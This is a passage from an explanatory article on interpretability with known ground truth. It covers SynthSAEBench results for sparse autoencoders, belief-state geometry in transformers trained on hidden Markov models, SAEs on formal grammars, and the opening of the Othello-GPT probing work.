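If the scores were independent, the features would fire independently too. To correlate the scores, the program draws 25 random numbers that all features share, and computes each score as a weighted sum of these plus a random number specific to that feature. Features with similar weights tend to fire together, and features with opposite weights tend not to. The weights are random and quite small, so in the standard settings the correlation between two features' scores is typically only about 0.05, positive or negative.

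The program then draws each firing feature's strength from a normal distribution around that feature's own mean and replaces negative values with zero. Next it applies the hierarchy, a collection of trees in which a child feature, such as "dog", can be active only if its parent, such as "animal", is. Siblings can't be active together, so if "dog" and "bird" both fire, the program keeps one at random and sets the other to zero. It also multiplies each child's strength by the parent's strength divided by the parent's mean, so "dog" is stronger when "animal" is stronger.

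These rules would make children rarer than intended, so the program raises their initial firing probabilities to compensate.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose we want three features, animal, dog and bird, to fire on 40%, 20% and 10% of samples respectively, but have only two dimensions to represent them. We can place them 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier example of superposition, with animal at (1, 0), dog at (−0.5, 0.87) and bird at (−0.5, −0.87).

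Dog can fire only when animal does, so it has to fire on half of those samples to reach 20% overall. Its initial probability must be above half because it loses some ties to bird. The benchmark's correction sets it to (0.2/0.4) × (1 + 0.1/0.4) = 62.5%, and the same calculation gives bird 37.5%. If the scores are independent, dog ends up active on 20.3% of samples and bird on 10.3%, close to the targets.

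Now take a sample on which all three fire and dog wins the tie. Animal has a strength of 6, compared with a mean of 5. Dog's strength is 4, which the program scales up to 4 × 6/5 = 4.8. With no bias, the activations are

6 × (1, 0) + 4.8 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (3.6, 4.2)

The simplest way to recover a feature's strength is to measure how far the activations point in its direction. This gives 3.6 instead of 6 for animal, 1.8 instead of 4.8 for dog, and −5.4 instead of 0 for bird, because each direction overlaps with the others. The activations are also only two numbers, which can't determine three strengths. Strengths of 7, 5.8 and 1 would produce the same activations, and an SAE can rule them out only because they use three active features where two are enough.

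### Absorption and hedging

The answer with the fewest active units can be wrong. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied an SAE for Gemma-2-2B in which one unit fired on words beginning with S, but not on "short". A separate unit for "short" fired instead, and ablation showed that it supplied the information about the first letter. They call this feature absorption, in which a unit for a general concept does not fire where units for more specific concepts have taken over its role.

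They reproduced the effect with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four units recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent), the SAE learned one unit for the parent without the child and another whose direction combined the two. Combining them lowers the total activity when both fire. If both features have strength 1 and lie at right angles, separate units have a total activity of 2, while a single unit pointing halfway between them has an activity of 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty on activity favours the combined one, even though it doesn't match the true features.

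Absorption gets worse as an SAE gets wider. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes another problem, hedging, which gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. If an SAE has too few units for all the features, and the features are correlated, its units mix several features together. The reconstruction error, rather than the sparsity penalty, causes this mixing.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose an SAE has only one unit to represent two features of strength 1 at right angles. The first feature fires alone on 30% of inputs, both fire on 10%, and the second never fires alone. If the unit points exactly along the first feature, it misses the second completely, and the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting the unit about 17 degrees towards the second feature lowers the average to 0.07, because it more than halves the error on inputs with both features and adds only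 a small error when the first appears alone. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found signs of hedging at every width they tried, up to 65,536 units, with much more at 4,096 units and below.

### The standard settings and scores

The standard version of the benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Firing probabilities fall from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and about 34 features are active at once. 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, contain 10,880 of the features. The other 5,504 belong to no tree.

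Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 units, a quarter of the number of features in the synthetic data, because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has units. Training on 200 million samples takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU. They score the trained SAEs in three main ways.

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (total variance of a)

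where â is the rebuilt vector. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average activation scores 0.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the SAE's directions match those of the true features. It pairs each unit with a different feature so that the total match is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarity across pairs. Because there are only 4,096 pairs, features without a unit do not lower the score, and an SAE could have a perfect MCC while missing three quarters of the features.

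F1 measures whether units fire at the right times. Suppose a unit fires on 100 samples, its best-matching feature is active on 160, and both happen on 80. The unit's precision is 80/100 = 0.8 and its recall is 80/160 = 0.5. F1 combines the two as 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. The benchmark reports the average F1 over all units.

### How well SAEs recover the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE:

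- Standard L1 SAEs use the charge on total activity described earlier.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so that some inputs can use more units than others.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each unit and set any activation below it to zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed to prevent absorption, must rebuild the input several times, first from a small set of units and then from larger sets that contain it. This pushes general features into the early units.
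- Matching Pursuit SAEs, from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), choose units one at a time, subtracting each unit's contribution before choosing the next. On the activations (3.6, 4.2), such an SAE with the correct directions would pick animal first and then find dog in what was left.

The table gives results for SAEs with an average of 25 active units, which is about the average number of active features among the 4,096 most common. The last column shows F1 with 20 active units instead. The numbers come from the documentation for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*.

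| Type of SAE | F1 | MCC | Explained variance | F1 with 20 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| JumpReLU | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Standard L1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although three of the other four types reconstructed the activations better. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction, but its units were the least reliable, with the worst F1. A researcher who could measure only reconstruction, as is often the case with language models, would have chosen Matching Pursuit.

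The Matryoshka lead depends on the number of active units. With 20 active units, it shrinks to about 0.04 in F1, and BatchTopK is slightly ahead on MCC (0.753 to 0.746). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the drop to Matryoshka units that almost never fire when few units are active.

For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using labels for when the feature is active. These probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. A linear model can therefore read this information from the activations, but the SAEs failed to extract it without labels. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because each probe's cut-off was tuned for F1, while an SAE unit counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero.

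### Better reconstruction from worse features

Because the features are known, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could change the amount of superposition and see how each score changed. They kept the number of features the same and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. The feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions.

As overlap increased, explained variance fell for most types of SAE but rose for Matching Pursuit SAEs, even as their MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit chance overlaps. This seems plausible because, in a crowded space, what remains of the activation after the first few steps is more likely to lie close to some unit's direction, whether or not the matching feature is active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more flexible encoders may generally overfit like this, which could explain why the simple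 encoder of a standard SAE has been so hard to outperform.

Later work on the same benchmark suggests that a limited amount of flexibility helps. In a 2026 post, *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin describes having Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, work on improving the SAEs by running experiments in a loop, with occasional suggestions. It raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the probes. One of its changes came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, an older field that also breaks signals into sparse sums. With this change, the SAE first estimates which units are active, then uses the reconstruction error to refine the estimate. With more than three rounds of refinement, explained variance rose but the units no longer tracked the true features well, much as with Matching Pursuit.

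Bussmann also used Claude agents and reported an even higher F1 of 0.989 in a comment on the post. Bussmann's method checks each active unit after encoding and switches it off if removing it would not hurt the reconstruction. The original gap between SAEs and probes therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on what SAEs can do with this data.

The directions have proved harder to fix. Claude's changes raised MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. To see how much higher it could go, Chanin trained a decoder on the true feature strengths, equivalent to having a perfect encoder, and got about 0.87. With only 4,096 units, the decoder reconstructs the activations better if its directions also absorb some of the features that have no unit of their own, so even a perfect encoder leads to hedged directions. Part of the shortfall in MCC therefore comes from the decision to train narrow SAEs on squared error. Chanin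 and Garriga-Alonso defend that decision by arguing that SAEs for language models are in the same position, and that researchers need to solve the problem of recovering clean features with too few units.

### Do the results transfer to language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models, because five patterns seen in language models also appear on the benchmark. Matryoshka SAEs learn good features but reconstruct activations relatively poorly, and the reverse is true of Matching Pursuit SAEs. Probes outperform SAEs. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs perform about equally well. Allowing more active units raises recall and lowers precision.

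The Matryoshka result is the most persuasive of these. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and did better on probing tasks than other SAEs, at a small cost in reconstruction. The synthetic data could easily have produced a different ranking. Matryoshka SAEs also stayed ahead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the strength of the correlations, made features rarer, or used a hierarchy twice as deep. The main exception was that standard L1 SAEs had the best MCC when feature strengths were much more variable.

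Other matches are weaker evidence. Almost any detector gains recall and loses precision when it fires more often. All five patterns were also known before the benchmark existed, and it includes hierarchy and correlation because these were known to cause problems for SAEs. Reproducing known results with properties chosen for that purpose is easier than predicting new results.

The ranking also depends on how the SAEs are trained. Korznikov and colleagues, in a study comparing SAEs with random baselines, ran SynthSAEBench with their own training settings and a different measure of recovery. Matryoshka came last of the four types they tested. With 20 active units, it scored 0.31, compared with 0.44 for JumpReLU and 0.64 for TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included. The language-model results in the comparison are not entirely reliable either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks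 Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to audit the usual scores and found two of them unfit for evaluating SAEs.

A more direct test is whether changes that improve an SAE on the benchmark also improve SAEs trained on a language model. Chanin tried this with Claude's changes and got no clear result. The iterative encoder seemed to break at the setting that worked best on synthetic data, and at gentler settings any benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. Testing one change properly could cost more than $1,000 in computing. Chanin suspected that Claude had partly optimised for this particular set of 16,384 features, and planned to build a range of synthetic models with different properties.

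The lower-bound argument is more limited, since it concerns only failure. When SAEs do badly on language models, a common defence is that the models' features may not be linear. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs struggle even when the features are perfectly linear, so the bottleneck must be in the SAEs. Their results show that linear features don't guarantee that SAEs succeed. They don't show that features in language models are linear, so nonlinear features and flaws in the SAEs could both contribute to the poor results. Some concepts may correspond to curves or surfaces in the activations instead of single directions, and the benchmark includes no such features.

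The argument also assumes that the synthetic data is easier than a language model in every way that matters, which may be false for superposition. In the benchmark, the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random directions would overlap less than this in a space of 6,000 or more dimensions, a realistic size for a large language model. An SAE that fails on the benchmark because of heavy overlap might do better on a large model.

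The right settings are unknown because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge, they cannot tell how many features a real model has, how correlated those features are, or how deep their hierarchies go. They matched what they could measure, such as the average length of the activation vectors in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Varying the other settings shows which results are sensitive to them, but only for models that the formula can describe.

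Another limitation is that no network computed these activations. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, training determined which features were stored and how they were arranged. In SynthSAEBench the directions are random, so a child feature such as "dog" is no closer to its parent "animal" than to an unrelated feature. As with the simpler synthetic data described earlier, there is also no computation that an SAE unit could help explain.

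## Sequences generated by hidden Markov models

Researchers can also train a network on data whose hidden causes they control, without steering the network towards a chosen circuit. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a simple source of such data. It moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. The network receives only the tokens and learns to predict the next one.

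The hidden state never appears in the data, so it can only be inferred from the tokens. But the researcher knows every probability in the process and can calculate exactly how likely each hidden state is after any sequence of tokens. These probabilities form the belief state, which contains all the information in the past tokens that helps predict future ones. Encoding it would therefore help a network predict well.

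### Updating a belief

Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, and keeps its current state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits token 0 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits token 1. At the start, both states are equally likely. If the first token is 0, Bayes' rule gives the belief in A:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The state may change before the next token, which moves the belief back towards even odds:

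0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682

The predicted chance of another 0 is then

0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641

If the second token is 1, the belief in A falls to 0.380. The same two tokens in the opposite order give 0.506, because recent tokens are better evidence about the current state. A network that only counted tokens would compute the same belief for both orders.

With more states, the same calculation uses one matrix per token. The entry in row i and column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The new belief is

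b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of b T⁽ˣ⁾)

In the example, the matrix for token 0 has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.27). Observing token 0 updates the belief from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.682, 0.318).

### The ceiling on prediction

After the first 0 in the example, the best guess for the next token is 0, which is wrong 36% of the time. No network can do better, because the error comes from randomness in the process. The researcher can compute this limit on performance.

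Language models train on cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give the standard proof that the exact Bayesian prediction minimises it in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. In the example, predicting 0.641 gives an expected loss of 0.653 nats (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits), while predicting 0.5 gives 0.693. A network's excess loss is the difference between its loss and the minimum. Transformers can get very close to the minimum. Agarwal and colleagues gave their transformer a new HMM in every sequence, described at the start, and its predictions differed from the exact ones by only 0.00011 nats on average. The minimum falls as evidence accumulates, and *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) extends the theory to predict this fall when the training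 data mixes several processes.

A small excess loss can still be misleading if there was little to learn. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained transformers on HMMs with four states and six tokens. The easy, medium and hard versions differ in how clearly the tokens reveal the state. Training stopped once a network came within 0.02 nats of the minimum loss. In the hard version, however, the emission probabilities imply that knowing the hidden state exactly would lower the loss by only about 0.019 nats per token, compared with predicting from token frequencies alone. A network could therefore meet the standard while ignoring the context. The benchmark's failure to recover hidden states in the hard version may only mean that the networks had not learned to track them.

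### Mess3 and RRXOR

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained transformers encode belief states. Its main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the process keeps its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. Even an observer who could see the current hidden state would guess the next token correctly only 77% of the time.

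A belief about three states consists of three numbers that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. After many tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal of copies within copies.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 10 tokens. They fitted a linear regression (a form of linear probe) from the transformer's 64-dimensional final activations to the exact beliefs. The regression's outputs reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting procedure alone. The regression's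 error also fell as the transformer trained.

In Mess3, the correct next-token probabilities are an invertible linear function of the belief, so a network that represented only those probabilities would show the same fractal. The second process, RRXOR, makes it possible to tell whether a network represents the beliefs or only the next-token probabilities. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows the position in this cycle can predict every third token but has to guess the others, so accuracy can't exceed two thirds in the long run. The process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones.

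Shai and colleagues decoded beliefs from the RRXOR network's activations and measured the distances between them. These closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) but not those between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore held information about later tokens, although the network was trained only to predict the next one. The regression succeeded only on the activations of all layers together, so no single layer held all of this information. Because the regression was fitted to output beliefs, the match shows that the information was available, but not that the network itself arranged it in this geometry.

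The theory also constrains transformers less than recurrent networks, because a recurrent network has to carry everything it needs from one token to the next, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with handwritten weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the linear encoding they found in trained networks.

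Infinitely many HMMs can produce the same sequences, so the one that generated the data is not the only possible answer key. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), recurrent networks and transformers learned representations with far fewer dimensions than an ordinary HMM would need for the same data. A benchmark that required every hidden state of the original HMM to appear in the activations could penalise a method for correctly identifying a simpler representation.

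### How attention approximates the update

The 2024 experiments did not test how a network computes its beliefs. The exact update is sequential, since each belief depends on the one before, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a single attention layer could do instead. It can treat each earlier token as separate evidence and add up the effects:

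approximate belief = π + Σ (belief given only token s − π)

Here π is the belief before any tokens, and the sum runs over all tokens so far. In the two-state example, a 0 raises the belief in A by 0.227, and this effect is multiplied by 0.8 at each later step. After two 0s the formula gives 0.5 + 0.227 + 0.182 = 0.909, while the exact belief is 0.851. After three it gives 1.05, which is impossible for a probability, while the exact belief is 0.905. A later part of the network therefore has to correct the sum after the attention layer.

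Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. The formula predicts that a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, and the attention weights declined at about that rate. The activations after attention formed a fractal that matched the formula but looked quite different from the true one. The MLP then reshaped it into roughly the correct form.

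The formula also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If x is above 1/3, the process rarely keeps its state, and the factor 1 − 3x is negative. A token is then evidence against its matching state one step later, but evidence for that state two steps later. Attention weights can't be negative, and networks with a single head performed worse. Networks with two heads used one for even distances and the other for odd distances, with opposite effects.

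These results show more than a successful probe would, because the theory predicted part of the circuit in advance. But the formula fitted best when each state emitted its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, whereas the original experiment used 0.85. The networks also had only one layer.

More training may not remove the approximation. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original experiment, and both the excess loss and the probe's error kept falling. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually rose again and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was converging on an approximation it could express, because a finite transformer can't represent the exact beliefs. If so, even a perfect description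 of the network would differ slightly from the benchmark's ground truth.

### Several hidden processes, and a test for SAEs

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side, three of them versions of Mess3. At each step they merged the five outputs into one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the token reveals its parts. A network could track a single joint belief about all five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which take two dimensions each. If the processes are independent, both options allow the best possible predictions.

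The trained transformers represented the five beliefs separately, in nearly orthogonal subspaces. Eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variance in their activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Networks large enough for a joint representation did much the same. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the five beliefs, because an unlikely output from one process suggests that the whole token is noise. Representing the beliefs separately then loses information, but the networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions early in training, and expanded them later if the noise was heavy.

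SAEs are not well suited to finding such beliefs, because they are designed to find features that are usually absent. In Mess3 every state always has some probability, and the belief varies continuously. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned a similar five-part process, then grouped SAE units with related decoder directions. Each part matched a different group. The groups predicted the true beliefs with an average R² of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. These figures come from the best of many settings, which would have been harder to choose without knowing the true beliefs.

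Individual units in Levinson's SAEs fired in particular regions of a belief triangle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this tiling and notes that an SAE can do it and still have low reconstruction error. A benchmark that required one SAE unit per hidden variable would count tiling as a failure, even when the units together preserve the belief.

In Abdullah X's benchmark, using an SAE made it slightly harder to recover how the hidden states change, but the SAE had only 128 units and little training. Levinson also searched for triangles in the language model Gemma-2-9B, where nobody knows the true hidden variables. Position in the triangle predicted the next token better than any single unit did in five of 13 candidate groups and in none of the three random comparison groups. But when Levinson tried to steer the model's text, most candidates did no better than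 the random groups.

### Whether the network uses the belief

A linear probe can decode beliefs even from an untrained transformer. Abdullah X fitted the same probe to trained and untrained transformers. In the medium version, the decoded beliefs differed from the exact ones by 0.0246 nats for trained networks and 0.0247 for untrained ones. A probe on the last four tokens, without a network, had a smaller difference of 0.0114 nats. This fits Heap and colleagues' suspicion that random networks preserve patterns already present in their input.

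Interventions gave stronger evidence. X sorted activations into four clusters meant to match the hidden states, then replaced one activation with another from the same cluster or a different one. In the easy version, a replacement from the same cluster changed the output by 0.009 nats, and one from a different cluster by 0.236 nats. In the medium version, the changes were 0.007 and 0.080 nats.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran the causal test missing from the original Mess3 study, using the same trained network. They fitted an ordinary regression to predict the beliefs from the activations, then changed the activations just enough for the regression to output a different belief. If the network used the directions the regression found, its predictions should have changed to match the new belief. The predictions barely changed, even though the regression decoded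 the beliefs almost perfectly.

They compared it with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks directly for directions where swaps have the intended effect. Both columns show mean squared errors:

| Method | Error in decoding beliefs | Error in output after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
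| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal component of the activations (the uncorrelated directions in which they vary), the weight is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the belief, while another has a variance and a covariance of 0.000001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.1 and 1, so the almost motionless direction dominates. With λ/n = 0.01, its weight drops to 0.0001, while the other weight hardly changes. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, small enough to be rounding error, received 91.5% of the ordinary regression's squared weight.

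The network appears to use something close to the belief, because interventions with the other two methods mostly worked. But the directions those methods found reproduced the fractal with visible distortions. The directions that gave the most accurate picture of the beliefs had almost no effect on the output. Testing the regression on held-out sequences would not have revealed this problem, because it still decoded beliefs well there. Emneby and colleagues chose λ based on the results of interventions, which is possible only when the correct output after an intervention is known.

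Pretrained language models show a similar gap. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) prompted them with long HMM sequences, without further training. Beliefs about the hidden state could be read from the first layers of Qwen-3-1.7B. But when the tokens revealed little about the state and the state changed slowly, replacing the whole activation in those layers did not redirect the prediction, while replacing it in later layers did. Beliefs could also be read from OLMo-2-1B, which predicted less well, but replacing its activations did not redirect the prediction at any layer.

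More than one algorithm could produce good predictions and causally relevant activations. Dai and colleagues also trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a three-state HMM. Its attention gathered the most recent tokens, and its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. The network had learned to predict well from a short window, without updating an estimate of the hidden state at each token.

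## Formal grammars and board games

A hidden Markov model has a fixed number of hidden states, so it can't track structure that nests to any depth, such as brackets inside brackets. Formal grammars can generate such structure. In board games, the hidden structure is the position, which the list of moves determines but doesn't show. In both cases researchers know every rule the data follows, but a network trained on the data may implement those rules differently.

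### A grammar with four rules

A probabilistic context-free grammar starts from one symbol and keeps replacing symbols according to rules until only words are left. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol add up to 1. "Context-free" means that the choice of rule depends only on the symbol itself and not on its neighbours. Here is a small example:

| Rule | Probability |
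|---|---|
| S → NP VP | 1 |
| NP → N | 0.7 |
| NP → Adj N | 0.3 |
| VP → V NP | 1 |

S is the start symbol, NP is a noun phrase and VP is a verb phrase. N, V and Adj stand for a noun, a verb and an adjective, each drawn from a list of words. One possible sentence is "old dogs chase cats". Its parse tree shows which rules produced it:

```
S
├── NP
│   ├── Adj: old
│   └── N: dogs
└── VP
    ├── V: chase
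    └── NP
        └── N: cats
```

The probability of getting this pattern of adjective, noun, verb and noun is 1 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.21.

A network trained on such sentences receives only the words, but it has to infer something about the tree to predict the next word well. For example, "dogs" and "cats" are both nouns, but a verb must follow "dogs", while the sentence ends after "cats".

### Grammatical variables in sparse autoencoders

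Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three grammars:

- Dyck-2 generates correctly matched brackets of two types, such as ( [ ] ).
- Expr generates arithmetic expressions with the operator first, so that 3 + 5 becomes + 3 5. Operators take one, two or three arguments.
- English generates simple sentences from six parts of speech, with ten words for each.

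A program can follow Expr with one counter for the number of expressions still needed. The counter starts at 1, and a symbol that takes n arguments adds n − 1 to it. On "+ 3 neg 5", where "neg" takes one argument, the counter goes from 1 to 2, 1, 1 and finally 0, which means the expression is complete.

The transformers had two layers, and more than 99% of the sequences they generated were valid. Menon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations between the two layers, looked through the units by hand and proposed explanations for some of them. They then measured how well each explanation correlated with the unit's activation:

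| Grammar | Explanation of the unit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Expr | Exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 |
| Dyck-2 | At least 11 unclosed brackets | 0.924 |
| English | Adverbs | 0.999 |
| English | Adjectives | 0.985 |
| English | Verbs | 0.964 |
| English | Conjunctions | 0.932 |

The English results are the least surprising. A unit can pick out adjectives by responding to ten particular words, without representing any grammar. The counter and the bracket depth are harder because they depend on everything earlier in the sequence. The SAEs for English and Dyck-2 were also not very sparse, since up to 128 of their 1,024 units could be active at once and the activations had only 128 dimensions.

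### Units that correlate but have no effect

Menon and colleagues then tested whether the network used these units. They replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, held one unit at a fixed value for every token, and had the network generate text. For the Expr counter, they gave it unfinished expressions that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts. The network added the right number each time, whether they set the unit to zero, its maximum or the negative of its maximum. Changing the adjective unit had essentially no effect on the mix of words or on how often the sentences were grammatical, and the units for other parts of speech gave similar results.

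The network stopped in the right places, so it must have kept count without depending on that unit. Other units may have carried the same information, or the second layer may have recomputed the count from the earlier tokens. Changing one unit in one layer can't distinguish these possibilities.

Whether an SAE worked at all depended heavily on how it was trained. Menon and colleagues measured how often the network still produced valid sequences when it ran on the SAE's reconstructions. The table gives these rates as percentages, averaged over SAEs of different sizes and sparsity settings. Normalising means rescaling vectors to a standard size.

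| Grammar | L1, no normalising | TopK, no normalising | TopK, inputs normalised | TopK, inputs and reconstructions normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 0.01 | 49.27 | 50.02 | 0.06 |
| Expr | 33.31 | 99.88 | 99.76 | 0.00 |
| English | 0.29 | 92.46 | 80.79 | 0.37 |

L1 SAEs, which use the standard penalty on total activation, scored poorly almost everywhere. The scores are averages, so a poor one doesn't mean that every SAE in the group failed. But a researcher who tried only one of these training methods could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about what the network represents.

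To find units that do affect the output, Menon and colleagues added a term to the training objective. It takes the SAE activations z₁ and z₂ for two tokens in the same sequence and compares a blend of them with a blend of the outputs they lead to:

L(causal) = ‖ g(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂) − (λg(z₁) + (1 − λ)g(z₂)) ‖²

Here g is the rest of the computation, from the SAE's units to the network's output, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this term, units for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had predictable effects. For instance, raising the adjective units made nouns more likely. However, the sentences quickly became ungrammatical as the effect grew.

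The new objective found no such units for nouns, and no interpretable units for Dyck-2 or Expr. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which is zero when g is linear and so favours features with a simple, direct effect on the output. Adjectives have such an effect because a noun always follows them. What follows a noun depends on the noun's place in the sentence, as with "dogs" and "cats", and the network needs attention to predict it.

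### The shape of a concept

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used the same English grammar to study why different SAEs find different concepts. They argue that each type of SAE can only detect concepts whose activations are arranged in a certain way.

A unit in a standard or JumpReLU SAE fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Hindupur and colleagues demonstrated this limit with artificial clusters of points in a plane, some near the centre and others further out. No straight line could cut off an inner cluster without including points from other clusters, and the best F1 for an inner cluster was at most 0.5. TopK SAEs are limited in a different way, because they use the same number of units for every input even though some concepts vary in many more dimensions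 than others.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Each of its units has a stored point and fires when the activations are close to it. In a two-layer transformer trained on the English grammar, the parts of speech formed clusters with different numbers of dimensions. TopK needed a different number of active units to reconstruct each cluster well. The best SpaDE units reached a perfect F1 score. Standard and JumpReLU SAEs had lower F1 scores, which peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech.

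Hindupur and colleagues gave the older SAEs an advantage by reporting those SAEs' best results from a range of settings while using fixed settings for SpaDE. But they scored only how well units matched parts of speech, which the current word already reveals, and did not test whether changing a SpaDE unit changes the network's output. They don't claim that SpaDE is the best SAE in general.

### One Othello network, two sets of labels

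In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of squares, such as "C4", and was not given the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate on test games was still only 0.02% in another run where the training data excluded every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening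 moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much less often than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation had no simple linear form.

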